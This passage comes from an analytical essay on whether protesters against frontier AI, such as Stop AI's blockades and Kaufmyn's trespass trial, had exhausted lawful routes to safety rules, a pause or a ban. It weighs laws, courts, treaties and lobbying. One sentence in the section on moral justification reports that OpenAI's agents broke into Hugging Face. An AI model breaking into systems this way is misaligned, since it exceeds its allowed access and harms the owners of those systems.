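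Litigation could be very fast or very slow. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial, within weeks, faster than any legislature discussed so far could act. But judges grant one only when the plaintiff has a strong case and faces irreparable harm, and Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for one in March 2025. Musk's federal case took about 21 months to reach a verdict. At that pace, the nonprofits would get theirs in August 2028, and the losing side could then appeal. Kaufmyn's forecast of one to three years dates from November 2025, so the verdict would come only about three months before that period ended.

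In February 2025 Kaufmyn could not realistically have obtained a court order to prevent a catastrophe that had not begun. She could have written to the two attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, which might have helped to obtain safety conditions but not a ban. A week before the sit-in at Anthropic in November 2026, a suit seeking something like a pause was filed against Anthropic and other defendants. A protester who wanted a pause might reasonably have expected the suit to fail, but no judge had ruled on it yet.

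A protester who turns out to be right about a catastrophe may still get no help from the courts. If the catastrophe seems distant and uncertain, a civil judge may rule that she has no standing to sue, and a criminal judge may rule that no emergency justified her trespass. Both rulings can be legally correct, but they leave her to rely on politics, and neither judge has examined whether politics can work in time.

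### Guilt and moral justification

A conviction for civil disobedience is weak evidence of whether the protester acted well, since an Alabama court convicted Rosa Parks too. Krueger has suggested that history may remember Kaufmyn as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk". Kaufmyn has played down the comparison, pointing to her short sentence. The comparison depends on her having been right about the danger, which a jury in a trespass case cannot establish.

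Judges also have reasons to be strict that do not apply to a person deciding what she ought to do. They must consider how a rule would work for every group that is certain of its cause, and they do not want juries to rewrite public policy. Someone making a moral judgement can consider a single protest and the evidence available that day. She does not have to follow *Schoon* in counting a petition to Congress as an alternative even when it has no chance of success. Nor does she have to excuse a protester because a judge in Boston once excused others without explaining why.

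Many defenders of civil disobedience, including Rawls and King, expected protesters to accept the legal penalty, partly to show respect for the law in general. Kaufmyn said before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences. In pleading necessity, she went further and claimed that she had committed no crime. A court could reject that claim even if her actions were morally justified.

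The evidence at Kaufmyn's trial is more useful for a moral judgement than the verdict. A defender of the blockade has to explain what a chain on a closed office achieved that a rally on the sidewalk could not, and the best answer is probably publicity. The start of the trial attracted little press coverage, but when Kaufmyn went to jail in August, news organisations in Britain and India covered the story and Democracy Now! broadcast an interview with her from San Francisco County Jail. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so journalists had other reasons to be interested in someone who had warned about the company. In the interview she talked about surveillance, jobs and suicides as well as extinction, and urged listeners to educate themselves about the people who run AI companies, which they can do without breaking any law.

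## The record at two dates and for three demands

Kaufmyn's trial did not settle whether AI protesters had lawful options left, so an answer has to come from what the lawful channels produced. The table shows the most that anyone had achieved on each demand as of early December 2026, whether a law, a bill or only a promise.

| Channel | Open or closed | Best result for safety rules | Best result for a pause | Best result for a ban | Time taken |
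|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State legislatures | Open for safety rules; no power over other countries | Laws in California, New York and Illinois | None | None | 694 days from the first bill to a law in force |
| Congress and the White House | Open for safety rules; a veto of the rest is likely until January 2029 | Bills in committee and a voluntary accord | A bill | A bill | No binding law after three years |
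| European Union | Open for safety rules; reaches only the European market | A law with large fines | Power to withdraw a model from the market | None | 1,929 days from proposal to enforcement |
| Summits and treaties | Governments talk but have not negotiated limits | Declarations and company pledges | Company promises to stop at limits they set themselves | None | No binding limit after three years |
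| Petitions, lobbying and protest | Open | Support from 125 British parliamentarians | Brief company pauses, mainly because of incidents | A British backbench bill | 21 months from ControlAI's first briefings to that bill |
| Courts and regulators | Open to attorneys general; doubtful for private plaintiffs | Conditions on OpenAI's restructuring | A lawsuit with no ruling yet | None | About 21 months to a verdict in Musk's case |

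The only binding laws campaigners have won are safety rules in American states and the European Union. None of the legislatures in the table has voted on a pause or a ban. Anyone who says lawful channels are exhausted therefore needs to say which demand they mean.

The strongest law, the EU's, was also the slowest. A campaigner who is short of time may have to settle for a weaker one.

### What a protester could know in February 2025

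On 22 February 2025, the day of the blockade, the news was mostly bad for people worried about AI. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five months earlier. Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January, and the Paris summit had ended 11 days earlier without a clause on catastrophic risk. SB 53 was still a bill, and legislators had not yet written its main provisions. No prominent American politician had proposed a ban on superintelligence.

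A version of the table for that day would list one binding law on frontier AI, the EU's, whose duties for developers had not yet begun. It would list the promise companies made in Seoul under "pause" and nothing under "ban".

If "last resort" means having tried everything, the blockaders were far from it on every demand. SB 53 was pending, ControlAI had been briefing British politicians for less than three months, and nobody had seriously proposed a ban to Congress.

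On the "no reasonable alternative" reading, whether lawful channels had been exhausted depends on the demand. Someone who wanted safety rules could still look to SB 53 and to the European duties due to begin that August. She had reason to be pessimistic, but she could say that nothing lawful could work in time only if she expected a catastrophe within about a year and a half.

Someone who wanted a pause or a ban had a better case that lawful channels were exhausted. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill much milder than a pause, even though he said he shared its aim, and a president hostile to regulation would hold the veto until January 2029. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of what campaigners for a pause could learn from protests against genetically modified crops, had already concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because the campaigners lacked political allies.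 But politicians seldom take up a cause unless someone asks them to, and hardly anyone had yet asked legislators for a pause.

### What had changed by December 2026

By December 2026 California's law was in force, the European Commission could enforce its own, and New York's was to take effect in January. A new Congress was about to sit. The verdicts on the last-resort condition changed less than this might suggest:

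| Demand | "Tried everything", both dates | "No reasonable alternative", February 2025 | "No reasonable alternative", December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Not met | Doubtful | Not met |
| Pause in the United States | Not met | Arguable if disaster comes before 2029 | Arguable if disaster comes before 2029 |
| Worldwide ban | Not met | Arguable if disaster comes before about 2034 | Arguable if disaster comes before about 2034 |

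The 2034 date assumes that the next president opens treaty talks on taking office in January 2029 and that the talks go as fast as those on the partial test ban, which would put a treaty in force at the end of 2033. "Arguable" means only that lawful channels may be too slow. The protester would still have to show that a sit-in could work sooner, and a treaty sought through a sit-in would depend on the same negotiations.

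The verdict changes only for safety rules, although the evidence on a pause or a ban has also moved, in both directions. Supporters gained a bill in Congress, a few sympathetic members and a lawsuit, but since February 2025 Trump and the British government have plainly refused them. A protester can now say who is blocking these demands and what reasons they gave, as King could in Birmingham.

Some people think that short timelines loosen the last-resort condition, because a channel that takes years cannot help someone who expects a catastrophe within months.

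### Later successes and earlier beliefs

Newsom signed SB 53 seven months after the blockade, which is evidence about how open the legislature already was. Suppose an observer in February 2025 thought it equally likely that California's chance of enacting a safety law that year was 10% or 50%. After the law passed, she should have been about 83% confident (0.5 ÷ 0.6) that the chance had been 50%.

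She could make that calculation only in September, so it does not count against a belief held in February. Likewise, if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too, his veto would not have shown that the blockaders had been reasonable to despair seven months earlier.

Information that was already public counts. That includes the first text of SB 53 and the EU's timetable, but not the break-in at Hugging Face or the result of the 2026 elections.

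Reichstadter blocked doors at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. The laws passed in between would have given him a strong reason to stop if he had been asking for safety rules. They give him much less reason because he wants AI development to end.

### Krueger, Stop AI and direct action

When Kaufmyn's trial opened, the AI researcher David Krueger urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately. Gazetteer SF reported that he said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads" and objected to the idea that people should simply "lie down and take it". His argument is serious. A company that builds something its own leaders say might kill everyone is imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, and nobody expects the victim of an armed robbery to wait for a new law. But a victim who fights back is trying to disarm the robber, while chaining a closed office does not remove the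 threat.

According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2024, and has since called many of the methods "silly". He thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He still wants governments, above all those of the United States and China, to enforce international limits on AI, and suggests that the most robust way would be to stop making advanced AI chips.

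Krueger also uses lawful channels. He has testified before a Canadian parliamentary committee, and in August 2026 he called for regulation and moratoriums in a Democracy Now! interview, *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*. Direct action seems to be his way of putting pressure on governments while he keeps talking to them. Direct action can also include lawful acts such as a march or a boycott, so his appeal at the trial does not commit him to the view that people must break the law.

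Stop AI also addresses its demand to governments. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* sets out a plan to win in court and keep blocking the doors, which would have let the group act without governments for a while. Kaufmyn's conviction was a serious setback to that plan.

In 2026 Stop AI began turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall. Gazetteer SF reports that this shift started before the court ordered the group to stay away from OpenAI, so the order was not the reason for it. Unlike King's campaigners, who negotiated first, Stop AI turned to the city's supervisors only after its blockade, so a refusal from them cannot have been a reason for it.

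The group's members also liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, according to *You can't trust violence*, an essay by someone who warned AI companies about Kirchner in 2025. The essay accepts that non-violent movements generally do better than violent ones, but points out that Chenoweth studied movements for independence or regime change rather than campaigns for a single policy. Comparing violent and non-violent movements also cannot show that a sit-in achieves more than a permitted march, because both are non-violent.

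### Yudkowsky and the force of law

In April 2026 someone firebombed Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted in the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), an essay on why such violence cannot help. He argues that if the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him, and that if a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its unused chips. In his view, a superintelligence built in Iceland would be as deadly to Americans as one built in California, so a ban works only if it holds everywhere.

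Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns whose benefits are roughly proportional to the effort, such as preventing one coal-fired power station, which keeps some carbon out of the air for good. Shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because the rest of the industry would reach the same result slightly later. He concludes that only a treaty can prevent extinction. It would confine the specialised chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision, and states would enforce it with force if necessary. He wants that force to be predictable, so that anyone can avoid it by obeying the law.

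He argues against violence, but part of his reasoning also applies to sit-ins. Even if a peaceful blockade stopped work at OpenAI, its rivals would carry on. His argument about replacement does not apply to a blockade meant to build support for a treaty. Its defenders only have to show that it builds more support than lawful protest would.

The argument counts equally against small lawful victories. Yudkowsky says that keeping a data centre out of one's state may hold down electricity prices there but will not prevent the end of the world. Stop AI's campaign at City Hall could succeed completely and still fail his test, unless the supervisors' support helped bring about something larger.

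Yudkowsky does report a success by ordinary persuasion. The sponsors of a proposed national ban on new data centres asked what he thought of it, and he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The sponsors later added a clause against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He does not name the politicians, and he says only that his words plausibly had some effect. Still, he writes that politicians are sometimes much more sensible than he had once believed. One conversation is weak evidence about Congress, but it was far less of a burden on him than a criminal trial would be.

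Yudkowsky's model for a treaty is the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He writes that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 built a coalition and then an international regime, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the regime despite their hostility. That rivals agreed is encouraging, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima.

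### PauseAI and lawful protest

In May 2024 some PauseAI members were debating sit-ins in the group's online forum, according to a WIRED article that Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes. The group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, was already dissatisfied with official progress. He called the Bletchley Declaration "only a small first step" and wanted binding treaties. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked out" Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. She describes her own work as "democratic change through democratic means".

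PauseAI gives several reasons for staying lawful. One is its reputation. Because people often dismiss its fears, it tells members that "we need to be extra careful to not look crazy". Another is that frightened people need something to do. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be isolated and desperate individuals, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, makes nearly the same case for her group's non-violent protests, so this reason does not help anyone choose between a march and a sit-in.

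Unlike those two reasons, a third depends on whether lawful channels work. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* acknowledges that some people have lost faith in democracy, but calls a pause "entirely achievable" and says politicians are beginning to take a stand after hearing from constituents. So PauseAI claims the lawful route is open, and others can check that claim against its results.

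The fullest account comes from Britain. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026) lists what the group did on around £100,000 a year: the politicians' open letter about Google DeepMind's Seoul commitments, two conferences and a parliamentary debate. Miller notes that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but gave it early access to the next major version, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. Google may have planned to do so anyway. If the letter did change Google's behaviour, lawful advocacy alone won a small safety measure.

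Miller's larger hope is a mass movement. About 300 people marched through London in February 2026, and he estimates that attendance at the group's protests doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, a protest would draw about 10,000 people in February 2029 and a million in late 2032. He expects a serious AI accident to speed up this growth.

A commenter on Miller's post doubted the trend. Half of the February marchers had come with another group, Pull the Plug, which campaigns on AI's existing harms. Counting only people who came to demand a pause, the commenter got attendances of about 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, which is growth but not clearly a steady doubling. The commenter estimated a chance of about 0.5% (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) that growth continues, an accident multiplies the crowd and the government responds. The commenter says these numbers are guesses, but supporters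 of lawful protest need such an estimate as much as blockaders do.

Another argument for obeying the law does not depend on PauseAI's results. In a discussion of animal rights activists, *MHR's Quick takes* argues that people who are unsure of their moral theory, or of the consequences of their actions, should generally reject lawbreaking in a Western democracy. MHR's example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to charities before being convicted of fraud. MHR argues that a firm norm against lawbreaking would have prevented that scandal without preventing the movement's greatest successes. FTX is not a close match for civil disobedience, though, because fraud depends on secrecy, while a blockader acts in public and waits for the police. The argument works better as a warning to people who are very confident that their ends are good.

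### Partial wins as concessions

Some campaigners think the laws of 2025 and 2026 are concessions designed to keep critics quiet. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* draws this lesson from SB 1047. The essay says the bill's supporters thought they were bargaining with the companies and would receive concessions in return for their own. The companies fought the bill anyway. "We were being played," the essay concludes, and it compares the campaigners to Neville Chamberlain trying to appease Hitler.

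Later events give the argument some support. Two governors accepted disclosure laws only after the bans on releasing dangerous models had been dropped. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 is an uncomfortable precedent, because governments did not open a complete ban for signature until 33 years later.

A comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* relays a darker version, in which skilled political operators take over the movement. The companies might form a body for "self-regulation", get it a seat on the panel that licenses research, and use it to shut out competitors while continuing their own work. The commenter's example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the American railways but may have ended up protecting them from competition.

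However, SB 1047 is poor evidence of a trick. The companies did not act together, since Anthropic eventually gave the bill cautious approval. The mild law that followed also did not end the pressure for stricter ones, since Illinois soon required the audits that California had dropped. As for a takeover by industry, another commenter replied that even a captured regulator might leave fewer companies racing each other than no regulator would. That is plausible, but the remaining companies would also be richer and harder to restrain.

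For someone who wants a ban, the argument is right about the danger, because a company can obey every one of these laws and still build superintelligence. That is a reason to ask for more, which she can do lawfully by rejecting SB 53 as bait and campaigning for the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced. To justify a blockade, she would also have to claim that legislators will never grant anything except bait, which is untested because no legislature has yet voted on her demand.

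### Money and access

Another argument is that campaigners are free to write, lobby and vote, but that this is worthless because officials listen to those with money. The evidence for unequal access is good, and includes the record of British ministers' meetings and the late weakening of SB 53.

Yet the companies keep losing fights they have spent money to win. They lost on SB 53, the European rules and the moratorium on state laws, which the Senate voted against, and they have lost to local campaigns against data centres. Waging Nonviolence (2026) counts at least 142 groups in 24 states and cites a report that local organisers' victories, which stopped or delayed projects, cost technology companies $156 billion in 2025. The figure is second-hand, and the delayed projects may still go ahead, but residents with little money evidently had a large effect on some very rich companies.

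Campaigners who have approached politicians mostly report that few other people contact them about AI. A maths teacher with no political connections, who helped to found PauseAI Australia, wrote in the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that contacting politicians directly "actually works", though far too slowly. Another volunteer there recalled a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although polls at the time showed widespread concern. In Tasmania, a single letter led to the offer of a meeting. *Explaining the Joke*, an essay in favour of a pause, calls politicians "surprisingly receptive" but says they need to know that constituents will support them.

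These are the impressions of committed volunteers, and it is easy to overvalue a meeting. PauseAI UK lists a film screening in Parliament among its achievements, but the sceptical commenter remembered hearing that only one or two MPs came. Australia also has little influence over the leading companies.

So far money has weakened laws more often than it has prevented them, which makes the argument a weak defence of blockades for safety rules. It is a stronger defence of blockades for a pause, which would cost the companies far more and which they would presumably spend far more to defeat. But it also counts against those blockades, because the blockaders want governments to impose the pause. If money has made officials ignore letters, it should make them ignore sit-ins too, unless the sit-ins change how people vote. In that case the blockades would work through elections, which the argument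 was supposed to show are worthless.

### Refusal by voters

Critics of the blockades argue that democracy gives people a right to be heard but not to win. In their view, if voters listen to the case for a pause and reject it, the channel has worked as it should, and campaigners who then block a door are trying to overrule their fellow citizens.

The principle is sound, but voters have not yet rejected a pause or a ban. In most 2026 races, both industry-funded networks wanted AI to grow, so few voters had the chance to choose either policy. The polls lean the other way. Besides the American surveys, Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites a British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. This shows support for rules in general, not specifically for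 a pause. The clearest refusal has come from Trump. Seven weeks later, voters gave both chambers of Congress to the other party, for many reasons besides AI.

A blockader could also reply that American voters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. If superintelligence would kill people in every country, most of those at risk have no vote in the United States, and children have no vote anywhere. This is a good reason to want a treaty, and Yudkowsky uses it to argue for one. It is a weaker reason for lawbreaking, because 20 people blocking a doorway in San Francisco have no mandate from the rest of the world either.

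The critics' argument could become much stronger in 2027. If the new Congress holds open hearings on a pause and then votes it down, campaigners could no longer say that nobody had considered their demand, though they could still believe that Congress had made a terrible mistake and try to elect different members in 2028.
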